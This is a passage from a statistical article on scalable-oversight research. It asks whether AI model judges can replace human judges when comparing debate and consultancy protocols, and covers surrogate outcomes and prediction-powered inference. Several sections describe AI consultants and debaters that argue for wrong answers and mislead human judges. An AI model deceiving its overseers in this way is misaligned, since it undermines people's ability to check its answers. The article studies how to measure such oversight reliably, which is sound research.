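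The disagreements are more informative than the overall agreement percentage. Researchers can count them separately for each protocol and record who was right. In the table, the person was right in all ten disagreements under protocol A and the model was right in all five under protocol B, a clear sign that the comparison between the protocols is unreliable. A small sample will contain few disagreements, so an even split is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

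Kim accepts replacing human judges with model judges where the quality being judged is well defined and mistakes have limited consequences, but not for safety assessments, which involve normative judgement. The question of whether a model can replace human judges doesn't arise when the model is the intended judge, as in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plans for training.

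## Do model judges and people favour the same protocols?

Three published experiments tested debate and consultancy with both people and model judges. In all three, debate scored higher than consultancy with both kinds of judge, although the margins differed and some were too small to distinguish from chance. Few other protocols have been tested with both, so there is little evidence on whether model judges would rank many protocols as people do.

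### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. A trial may instead measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour size for survival. In the hybrid design, the model's verdict is a surrogate for the human verdict.

A surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes well can still be a poor guide to whether a treatment helps them. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs also did harm that a count of irregular beats didn't measure. This is called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves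 the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The invented experiment with protocols A and B in the previous section follows the same pattern. The model agreed with people on at least 90% of questions under each protocol, but it favoured the protocol that was worse for them.

A short formula gives a condition under which this can't happen. Let M be the model's accuracy under a protocol. Let r be human accuracy on the questions the model gets right, and w human accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Overall human accuracy is then

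H = M × r + (1 − M) × w

If r and w are the same under both protocols, subtracting one version of this equation from the other gives

human protocol effect = model protocol effect × (r − w)

People usually do better on the questions the model gets right, so r − w normally lies between 0 and 1. The human effect then has the same sign as the model's effect and can't be larger. Trial statisticians often require something similar of a surrogate, namely that once they know its value, also knowing the treatment should not help them predict the outcome any better.

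In the invented experiment, r and w were not the same under the two protocols. People were right on 10 of the 30 questions the model got wrong under protocol A, but on none of the 25 it got wrong under protocol B. With real data, a human effect larger than the model's is a sign that the condition has failed, unless sampling error explains it.

### Same sign, different sizes

Khan and colleagues ran their final human test on 47 questions about science-fiction stories. GPT-4-Turbo argued in every protocol, and each argument was selected as the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 points with the GPT-4-Turbo judge, which is consistent with the formula.

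The step from direct answering to consultancy doesn't fit the formula. It raised human accuracy by 18 points, from 60% to 78%, but GPT-4-Turbo's by only 6, from 48% to 54%. People could apparently use a single adviser's help in ways the model couldn't. The comparison is rough because the human score for direct answering comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which may have been harder or easier than those used for consultancy.

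There is good evidence that debate outperforms consultancy on this task. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with people, changing the prompts, the debaters and the length of the arguments. Debate outperformed consultancy in every experiment that included both protocols. It also did so with each model judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

People and models may still have made their mistakes for different reasons. Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong human verdicts and found that in 74% of those after consultancy, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. After debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The model judges had other weaknesses, including a tendency to accept quotations marked as unverified. An unopposed consultant could exploit this, which may be one reason the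 models judged so badly after consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared people with four kinds of model judge on COVID-19 claims. Debate beat consultancy for all of them. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people and Qwen2.5-7B. When its prompt included a human participant's background and beliefs, GPT-4o was right 77.3% of the time if the debaters didn't know about this persona and 78.5% if they did.

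The study also measured how often the models gave the same verdict as the person who had judged the same claim:

| Protocol | Default model | Model with a human persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

After consultancy, the default model's verdicts barely helped predict individual human verdicts, since random guessing would agree with people half the time. Personas improved agreement after consultancy, but after debate they made the model more accurate without bringing its verdicts closer to people's. Even the 67.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims if their mistakes were unrelated.

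These figures let us calculate r and w after debate. People were right on about 77% of the claims that the default model got right and about 54% of those it got wrong, a difference of 0.23, whichever of the two default models the agreement figure describes. If the same values held after consultancy, Qwen's protocol effect of 19 points would imply a human effect of about 4 points, but the actual human effect was 10. The model's verdicts therefore gave the right sign but accounted for less than half of the human effect.

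Debate's advantage with human judges also varied by topic. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human results on climate change and reports an advantage of 4 to 10% across the two topics.

### Testing the human result of 2026

Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose significantly after debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%, p = 1.0). They conclude that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not".

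This conclusion is based on comparing two p-values, which does not test whether the gain differs between the groups. In the COVID-19 study, for example, debate's advantage was significant among people with mainstream views but not among sceptics, yet the difference in advantage between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

Carro and colleagues do not report a test that directly compares debate with consultancy for human judges. The judges gave 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. A standard test of this 8.9-point difference gives p ≈ 0.25.

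This test may be unfair to debate because the debate group started ten points behind. Comparing the two groups' gains gives a difference of 18.8 points in favour of debate (p ≈ 0.03). But this may overstate debate's advantage, because a group that happens to start with many wrong guesses has more room to improve and fewer right answers to lose. Reweighting both groups to the same starting accuracy gives debate an advantage of about 12 points (p ≈ 0.08).

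More data from the same study can help settle the question. Two further groups had discussions with other people or with language models. Before this, each person read a debate and answered alone, exactly as in the main debate group.

| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
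| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The three debate groups had done the same thing up to that point, but their final accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 63.0%. This 8.7-point spread is almost as large as the original difference between debate and consultancy. The main debate group's low starting point also looks like chance, since the other two groups started slightly above 50%.

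With all 324 people included, debate leads consultancy by 9.9 points in final accuracy (p ≈ 0.11) and by 12.7 points in gains (p ≈ 0.10). The evidence leans towards debate but doesn't establish that it is better than consultancy for people on these questions. The small consultancy group is now the main source of uncertainty. Differences in effort may also confound the comparison, because the consultancy group earned an average of £11.48 an hour and the main debate group £16.93.

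The study gives good evidence that people answered better after a debate than before it. Across the three debate groups, 58 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way (p < 0.001). The evidence that debate was better than consultancy is weaker.

Carro and colleagues used only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, under both protocols. Without any instructions about what to believe, it did 2.4 points better after debate than after consultancy. People's gain was larger, at 8.9 points, but the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the data can't show whether debate's advantage is larger for people, larger for Claude or the same for both.

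### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

According to the title of the 2026 study, people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. A change in accuracy, however, depends on both how many wrong answers a judge corrects and how many right answers the judge abandons. A judge who starts with few wrong answers therefore has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. Carro and colleagues report the judges' switches between answers, which makes it possible to separate corrections from abandoned right answers. The table covers people from the three debate groups and five commercial models that had no instructions about what to believe.

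| Judge | Right before debate | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 84% | 35% | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 90% | 18% | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 94% | 30% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 99% | 43% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94% | 63% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 100% | 43% | +3.0 |

Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and all five kept a larger share of their right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 wrong answers but abandoned 11 of its 180 right ones, so its accuracy barely changed. Much of the contrast in the paper's title comes from differences in the judges' initial accuracy. Claude is the exception, since it corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong answers.

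The table can't show that these models would gain more than people on questions they couldn't already answer. Each model had at most 30 wrong answers, and a question that a well-informed model gets wrong is probably different from one on which a layperson guesses wrong.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the models' initial advantage by adding a belief about the general topic to their prompts, correct in half of the runs and wrong in the rest. This brought starting accuracy close to 50%. After debate, GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, which is close to the human gain. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude changed by less than two points. A team that used one of these models to predict whether debate improves on people's first answers could have concluded that it does or that it doesn't, depending on the model.

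The same breakdown shows that debate's advantage over consultancy comes from people keeping more of their right answers. In the 2026 study, people kept 84% of their right answers after debate but only 56% after consultancy, while they corrected 35% of their wrong answers after debate and 41% after consultancy. The figures in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* lead to a similar result. People in that study kept 85% of their right answers after debate and 69% after consultancy, and corrected about 45% of their wrong answers under either protocol.

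In both studies, debate helped people more than consultancy did because it stopped judges who were already right from being misled, not because it corrected more mistakes. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer can talk a judge out of the right one, and an opposing debater makes this harder.

This may explain why the effect was so small for Claude. It kept 90% of its right answers after debate and 86% after consultancy, so misleading consultants seldom changed its right answers even without an opponent to rebut them. If this explanation is correct, tests that use a model judge with good knowledge of the subject will tend to understate the effect of debate on people who lack that knowledge. Debate had a large effect on the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which had no access to the stories' contents.

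A model given a false belief doesn't respond as a person with that belief would. When its prompt contained the wrong general belief, Claude was right 8.1% of the time after debate and 21.0% after consultancy, a 13-point advantage for consultancy (p < 0.001). People who held the wrong belief were right 44.4% of the time after debate and 34.4% after consultancy, a 10-point advantage for debate. The human groups contained only 45 and 32 people, and their difference is not significant on its own. Even so, a team that used Claude to simulate misinformed people would have favoured consultancy, which the human data don't support.

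The overall average hides this reversal. When its prompt contained the right belief, Claude did 18 points better after debate than after consultancy, but across both sets of runs debate's lead was less than three points.

### Rankings of more than two protocols

Agreement between model judges and people on the order of two protocols is weak evidence that they rank protocols alike in general. Random guessing would match the human order of debate and consultancy half the time in a single study, and one time in eight across all of three studies. These two protocols are also easy to order, because the consultant in these studies argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

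Carro and colleagues' study is a harder test because it compared five protocols, which form ten pairs. People and Claude put nine of the ten pairs in the same order, and a random ranking would do at least that well about 4% of the time. This result is less encouraging than it seems because the five results are not independent. Only consultancy, debate and group discussion involved separate sessions with people. For both kinds of voting, the researchers took people who had already read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three and counted their votes. A majority of three independent judges is more accurate than one judge whenever each is right more than half the time, so voting was likely to rank above a single judge.

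People and models also differed when Khan and colleagues, in the experiments on hidden stories, tested a version of debate in which someone questions the debaters after each round. People were equally accurate whether they asked questions or read a finished debate, but every model judge did worse on the transcripts with questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions in those transcripts, so the cause may be poor questions rather than how the model judges read the answers. Either way, screening with models would have counted against questioning, even though it did not make people less accurate.

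Voting also affected human and model judges differently. When Khan and colleagues pooled several human verdicts on the same question, accuracy rose under every protocol, by up to 10 points, and reached 95 to 98% after debate. Repeated votes from GPT-4-Turbo added 4 points after debate and nothing after consultancy, probably because repeated verdicts from one model share its mistakes. A team that uses model judges could therefore underestimate any protocol that relies on several human judges.

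A ranking of debaters provides one more test. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of their AI debaters, with model judges deciding the winners, and gave each debater an Elo rating, as used in chess. They then tried three of the debaters with human judges. The tournament ratings of these three were 141 for a version of GPT-4-Turbo, 79 for a version of Claude 2.1 and −60 for a version of GPT-3.5.

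By the Elo formula, model judges would prefer GPT-4-Turbo to Claude in about 59% of debates and Claude to GPT-3.5 in about 69%. Human judges were also clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo than with the other two debaters, but their results with Claude and GPT-3.5 were very similar, even though the model judges had found a much larger gap there. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Model judges also differ among themselves, since changing the judge moved some of the 20 debaters up or down the ranking.

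A model's response to a protocol can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in two orders, with the argument for the right answer either first or second. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 74.4% of the time before debate. After debate, it was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. The average over both orders, 62.8%, makes debate look harmful, but much of the problem was the model's preference for whichever argument it read first. Claude showed no significant effect of order, and Khan and colleagues found little sign of one among people who had read a debate.

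A protocol can also affect people's confidence differently from a model's, which matters if it accepts only confident verdicts and sends the rest for further review. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, although their accuracy had not improved. Claude's confidence fell from 85 to 81. A team that tested consultancy only on Claude would not have seen that it makes people overconfident.

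After debate, human judges were more accurate when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with confidence of at least 85, human accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, though fewer than three in ten verdicts remained. The same rule would have lowered accuracy for copies of Claude given a wrong belief in their prompts, because they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

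## Combining the two kinds of judgement with prediction-powered inference

A model judge that differs from people can still help researchers estimate human accuracy if they measure the difference. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures it on a sample of items that both have judged. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for sciences such as astronomy, where a program can classify far more galaxies than people can check. In an oversight experiment, the model judge's many results serve as the predictions and the human judges' few results serve as the measurements.

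### The basic estimator

In a hypothetical example, a team has 2,100 debates and wants to know how often people would pick the right answer after reading them. A model judges all 2,100, and people judge a random sample of 100.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 16 | 86 |
| Person wrong | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

On the other 2,000 debates, the model was right 76% of the time. On the 100 shared debates, people were right 12 points more often than the model. The basic estimator adds this gap to the model's 76%, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 88%.

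In symbols, let n be the number of shared items and N the number that only the model judged. Let Yₙ be human accuracy on the shared items, Fₙ the model's accuracy on the same items, and F_N its accuracy on the rest. Then

estimate = F_N + (Yₙ − Fₙ)

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the gap between predictions and measurements the rectifier.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to true human accuracy if the team repeated the sampling many times. The team chose the shared items at random, so Fₙ and F_N have the same expected value and cancel out on average, leaving the expected value of Yₙ, which is human accuracy. This holds however accurate the model is. If the model were wrong about every debate, the estimate would be 0 + (86 − 0) = 86%, the same as the human result alone.

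A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. The variance of the basic estimator is

Var(Y − F) / n + Var(F) / N

The difference Y − F is +1 on 16 of the shared items, −1 on 4 and 0 on 80, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186. Dividing this by 100 and adding 0.182 / 2,000 gives the combined estimate a variance of 0.00195, or a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The 100 human judgements alone give a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or about 3.5 points, so adding the 2,100 model verdicts made the estimate less precise.

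This happens because people and the model disagree on 20 of the shared items, while people are wrong on only 14. The disagreements produce the sampling error in the gap, and the human mistakes produce the sampling error in human accuracy. When people are usually right, a model has to agree with them very often before the basic estimator helps.

### Giving the model less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adding a weight, λ:

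estimate = Yₙ + λ × (F_N − Fₙ)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic estimator, and setting it to 0 gives the human result alone. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the term in brackets is zero on average.

Written this way, the formula starts from the human result and adjusts it for which debates happened to be sampled for human judging. The model was right on 74% of the shared debates and 76% of the others, which suggests that the shared debates were slightly harder than average and that human accuracy on them was probably a little low too. The basic estimator raises human accuracy by the full 2 points, although it varies less with debate difficulty than the model's accuracy does.

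The variance for a given λ is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F)] / n + λ² Var(F) / N

and it is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)]

In the example, the covariance is 0.70 − 0.86 × 0.74 = 0.0636 and the variance of the model's results is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. With n/N = 0.05, λ is about 0.31. The estimate is 86 + 0.31 × 2 = 86.6%.

At this λ, the variance simplifies to

Var(Y) / n × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)]

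where ρ² is the squared correlation between human and model results, the share of the variation in human results that the model's results account for. Here ρ² is 0.17, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. To reach the same precision with people alone, the team would have needed about 120 human judgements, so its effective sample size is 120.

The model agreed with people on 80% of the debates, but its 2,100 verdicts improved the estimate only as much as 20 extra human judgements would have. Both were usually right, so they would have agreed on 67% of debates by chance. The correlation between their judgements reflects only how well the model distinguishes the debates that people get right from those they get wrong.

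The previous section's formula for human accuracy, H = M × r + (1 − M) × w, gives the same answer. People were right on 70 of the 74 debates that the model got right (r = 94.6%) and on 16 of the 26 that it got wrong (w = 61.5%). The model was right on 75.9% of all 2,100 debates, so human accuracy is 0.759 × 94.6 + 0.241 × 61.5 = 86.6%.

The best λ is r − w divided by 1 + n/N, where r − w is 0.33. The basic estimator therefore improves on human judgements alone only if r − w is more than about one half. In the COVID-19 study, r − w for the default model after debate was about 0.23. Adding that model's verdicts with the basic estimator would have made the standard error about a quarter larger than with human judgements alone.

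Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the weighted version on simulated data with 10,000 predictions and three levels of noise. It performed like the basic estimator when noise was low, like the human-only estimate when noise was high, and better than both in between. They also tested it on satellite deforestation data from 1,596 regions. When they treated most of the regions as labelled, leaving few with only predictions, the basic estimator did worse than the labels alone, and the weighted version did better than both.

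The improvement is often small, however. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that PPI++ uses a single λ for every item, even if the predictions are good on some items and misleading on others. In their example, predictions rise with the true value on one half of the data and fall with it on the other half. These patterns cancel out, so the covariance is zero and PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. If the noise in the outcomes is small, using only the predictions from the first half would reduce the variance by up to 16%. A model judge might similarly predict human judgements well on short debates and poorly on long ones, in which case a team could estimate a separate λ for short and long debates.

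### Older versions of the method

PPI is a new name for a combination of older ideas, as both papers on it acknowledge. Survey statisticians have long used the basic form, which they call the difference estimator. In two-phase sampling, they take a cheap measurement of every unit and an expensive one of a random subset, then use the cheap measurement to make the estimate more precise. Kim describes evaluation with model judges as two-phase sampling.

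Kim's version also splits the variance into a part that would remain even if people judged every item and a part that arises because a model judged most of them. In the example, the first part corresponds to a standard error of about 0.8 points and the second to about 3.1, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample and the model's limited ability to predict human results.

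The weighted form is also a control variate, a technique for making computer simulations more precise. Someone estimating the average of an uncertain quantity also tracks a related quantity whose true average they already know. If the related quantity comes out too low in a run, they raise their estimate of the first accordingly. Here the related quantity is the model's accuracy, which we know almost exactly from 2,000 extra verdicts.

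Doubly robust estimation comes from research on missing data. Missing human judgements can be predicted from the model's verdicts, which works if the predictions are right on average. Another method is to weight each human judgement by the inverse of its probability of being sampled, which works if those probabilities are right. A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods and is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. In medical or social data, researchers usually have to guess why values are missing. An oversight team chooses which items people judge, so it knows the probabilities exactly, and the estimate is valid even if the predictions are bad.

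### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have a different method for imperfect measurements. To estimate how many people have a disease from an unreliable test, they first work out how often the test misses the disease and how often it gives a false alarm. They then use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to calculate what share of people must be ill to produce the observed share of positive tests.

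In the debate example, a "positive" is a debate that the model gets right. The model got 70 of the 86 debates right where people were right, so its sensitivity is 0.814. It got 10 of the 14 wrong where people were wrong, so its specificity is 0.714. Human accuracy is then

(0.76 + 0.714 − 1) / (0.814 + 0.714 − 1) = 89.8%

The standard error is nearly 8 points because dividing by 0.528 almost doubles the sampling error in the numerator. The table compares the methods on the same data.

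| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 86.0% | 3.5 | 100 |
| Basic PPI | 88.0% | 4.4 | 62 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.31) | 86.6% | 3.2 | 120 |
| Error-rate correction | 89.8% | 7.7 | 20 |

The same order holds in general. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the error-rate correction is never more precise than basic PPI, and that the two are equally precise only if the model is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ makes the best possible use of the model's verdicts when results have two values, such as right or wrong. When scores have more than two values, estimating the average human score separately for each model score can be more precise than PPI++. It was in a simulation where the true values didn't rise in equal steps with the model's ratings,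 although both methods gave valid intervals.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations with binary results, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than basic PPI intervals. When the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the error-rate correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They then tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. The data included 414 to 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three other systems. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and the researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as known. Over 1,000 random splits, the intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with basic PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate correction. An interval 0.96 wide is almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Uncorrected model verdicts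 were worse still, because in some cases their intervals never contained the true value.

The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the model judges seem to have added no precision. This is consistent with their poor performance on the comparison with Qwen3-235B, where each judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 (1 is guessing and 2 is perfect). PPI++ protected the result from bad judges, but it couldn't add precision when their judgements carried so little information.

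One potential advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can still work when the human-judged debates are easier than the rest. Suppose the 2,000 remaining debates are much harder than the 100 that people judged, and true human accuracy on them is 60%. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model will also be right on about 60% of them. The error-rate correction then gives the correct answer, while basic PPI adds the 12-point gap measured on the 100 debates and gives 72%. But a model's error rates would probably change on harder questions, and a team that can draw its human sample at random from the full set doesn't need to assume they stay the same.

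### Estimating a protocol effect

An oversight team usually wants to know how much human accuracy differs between two protocols. If each protocol has its own questions and judges, the team can estimate human accuracy under each one, subtract one estimate from the other, and add their variances to get the variance of the difference.

Suppose the example so far describes debate, and the team collects the same amount of data for consultancy. People are right on 78 of the 100 shared consultancies, the model on 60 and both on 52. The model is right on 58% of another 2,000 consultancies. The best λ for consultancy is 0.21.

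| Method | Debate | Consultancy | Protocol effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 76.0% | 58.0% | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| People only | 86.0% | 78.0% | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Basic PPI | 88.0% | 76.0% | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| PPI++ | 86.6% | 77.6% | 9.0 | 5.1 |

On its own, the model gives a precise but misleading effect of 18 points. PPI++ removes the model's bias, but also most of its apparent precision. The corrected effect is 9 points with a margin of error of 10, so the team still can't rule out that debate makes no difference to people.

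The team could use the same questions under both protocols instead. For each question, it would subtract the human result under consultancy from the human result under debate, do the same with the model's results, and apply PPI++ to these differences. Arawjo advises teams with such designs to have humans judge the same items in every condition, because the paired corrections need a complete set of human scores for each item. Two different people would usually judge each question, one under each protocol.

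With paired data, ρ² measures how well the model's differences between protocols predict the human differences, which may be much harder than predicting individual results. The covariance between the two sets of differences is the human–model covariance within debate plus that within consultancy, minus the two covariances across protocols (people after debate with the model after consultancy, and the reverse). If human and model results are correlated only because the same questions are hard for both, all four covariances are about equal and the total is near zero. A model can therefore predict well which questions people get right without being able to predict which ones debate helps them with. The paired design may still be worthwhile, because subtracting one protocol's results from the other's also removes differences in question difficulty from the human data.

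### What has to be true

PPI makes no assumptions about the quality of the model, but it makes several about how the team collects its data.

**People must judge a random sample of items, with each item's chance of selection known.** Suppose that half of the team's debates are short and half are long. People score 4 points higher than the model on the short ones and 20 points higher on the long ones, an average of 12. If the team gives people only short debates to save money, basic PPI adds 4 points to the model's 76% and gives 80% instead of 88%. Tuning λ doesn't help, because the human results come only from short debates.

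The selection probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose that the team has 1,000 debates of each kind and people judge 80 short ones, with an average gap of 4 points, and 20 long ones, with an average gap of 20. The simple average of the gaps is 7.2 points, which is too low. But each short debate had an 8% chance of selection and each long one a 2% chance, so the team can count each short debate 12.5 times and each long one 50 times. The weighted average is (80 × 12.5 × 4 + 20 × 50 × 20) / 2,000 = 12 points, the correct figure. The correction fails only if some items had no chance of selection or the team doesn't know the chances.

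In Arawjo's simulations, corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to 5% even when the model judge had several biases at once, as long as the human sample was random. Paired tests were the most robust to small departures from random sampling.

**The protocol, the debaters and the judge's prompt must be the same for both sets of items.** Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, lists changes over time between the two sets as a limitation of the method. An oversight team could easily cause such a change by upgrading its systems halfway through. Suppose it updates the model judge after the human study, and the new version is right on 84% of the remaining 2,000 debates. Adding the old 12-point gap gives 96%, which is far too high. The team can correct this with little work by running the new judge on the 100 shared debates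 and recalculating the gap.

New debaters are a more serious problem. If they are better at misleading people but no better at misleading the model, human accuracy falls while the model's stays at 76%. Adding the old gap still gives an estimate of 88%, with the same standard error. The team can't detect the mistake from its existing data, so it needs human judgements of the new debates.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that the model's verdicts must also be independent of the human sample. If the team put the 100 human verdicts into the judge's prompt as examples, the model could copy them and the gap would shrink to zero. PPI would then give 76%, the uncorrected accuracy on the other 2,000 debates.

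**Each protocol needs its own human data.** If a team measures the gap between human and model accuracy under debate and applies it to consultancy too, the correction cancels when the team subtracts one accuracy from the other, and the estimated protocol effect is the same as with no correction. On Khan and colleagues' hidden stories, GPT-4-Turbo's gap was twice as large after consultancy as after debate. Applying the debate gap to consultancy would have put human accuracy under consultancy at 66% instead of 78%, and the protocol effect at 22 points instead of 10.

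There is a condition under which a model can rank protocols correctly without any human data. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, studied the ranking of AI systems by model judges. They proved that with two-valued scores and unlimited data, a single judge gives the right order if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every system. With three or more score levels, the order can be wrong even then. The two-valued case follows from the equation behind the error-rate correction:

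model accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × human accuracy + (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same under every protocol, a protocol with higher human accuracy always has higher model accuracy as well.

The debate studies contradict this condition. The factor in brackets can't be more than 1, so with constant error rates the model's protocol effect couldn't be larger than the human one. On both the hidden stories and the COVID-19 claims, the model's effect was about twice the human one. Sampling error could explain part of these differences, but they give little reason to assume constant error rates. Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that error rates vary. GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, although each figure comes from only about 50 human votes.

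### When there are few human judgements

The formulas for PPI++ treat λ as known, but the team has to estimate λ, usually from the same human judgements it uses to calculate the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe PPI++ as "essentially never worse" than either alternative, but this guarantee depends on large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) challenges the claim for samples of limited size.

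If the scores follow a normal distribution and model verdicts are unlimited, a textbook calculation shows that estimating λ multiplies the variance by (n − 2) / (n − 3). PPI++ then improves on the human judgements alone only if ρ² is greater than 1 / (n − 2). This threshold is about 0.01 with 100 human judgements and about 0.08 with 15. At the example's ρ² of 0.17, PPI++ with 15 human judgements would be as precise as about 17 human judgements alone, compared with 18 under the large-sample formula.

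Right-or-wrong results are more troublesome than this suggests, because the estimates depend on a few mistakes. In the example, λ is nearly the same as r − w, and w comes from the debates the model got wrong. The model got 26 of the 100 shared debates wrong, but with 15 shared debates it would get only about 4 wrong. The 95% margin of error for λ would grow from about 0.2 to about 0.5, larger than λ itself. In about 10% of samples of 15 debates, people would also get every debate right. The estimated λ would then be 0, estimated human accuracy would be 100%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero.

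λ doesn't need to be exact. In the example, any value between 0.2 and 0.4 gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, and any value between 0 and 0.63 is at least as precise as using people alone. A team with a pilot study could therefore choose λ in advance. A fixed value such as 0.3 keeps the estimate exactly unbiased and avoids fitting λ to chance patterns in the confirmation sample. However, if the pilot suggests a λ more than twice the best one, the estimate will be less precise than using people alone.

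The simplest of the other proposed remedies is to limit λ to values between 0 and 1, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in some of their methods. Arawjo pulls the estimated λ towards a more stable target. The adjustment depends on how uncertain the estimate is and fades as the human sample grows. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) uses repeated resampling both to choose λ and to calculate the interval. This avoids some of the mathematical approximations, but in Arawjo's simulations most resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proposes Bayesian alternatives and combines some of them with a tuned λ.

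Arawjo's software also does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human judgements per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The minimum is partly based on work by Eyre and Madras, who found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels.

A good model judge can make estimates from small human samples more precise. Divekar used 30 human-labelled shopping searches to estimate what share of the top four results were relevant. The standard error was 4.45 points with the human labels alone and 3.50 after adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 other searches. Reaching 3.50 with human labels alone would have taken about 48 labelled searches. Using Claude 3 Haiku instead gave a standard error of 3.86 and cost $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet. Using 3,000 searches instead of 60,000 made almost no difference, so most of the money spent on model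 judgements added very little precision.

Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a different problem. If a person and the model give the same verdict on all 30 shared items, the estimated gap and its standard error are both zero, and PPI treats the model as a perfect substitute for people. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items per condition to the shared sample, one where only the person is right and one where only the model is. The estimated gap stays at zero, but with λ at 1 its standard error rises to about 4.4 points, which better reflects what 30 items can show. Anyone who does this should report the made-up items.

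## How many human judgements are still needed

The number of human judgements needed in a confirmation sample depends mainly on how small a protocol effect the team wants to detect. Model judgements can reduce that number, but in the debate experiments published so far they would have reduced it very little.

### With people alone

A power calculation gives the number of judgements needed to detect a difference of a given size. The usual standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. To meet this standard, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). If p₁ and p₂ are human accuracy under two protocols, each protocol needs

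n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

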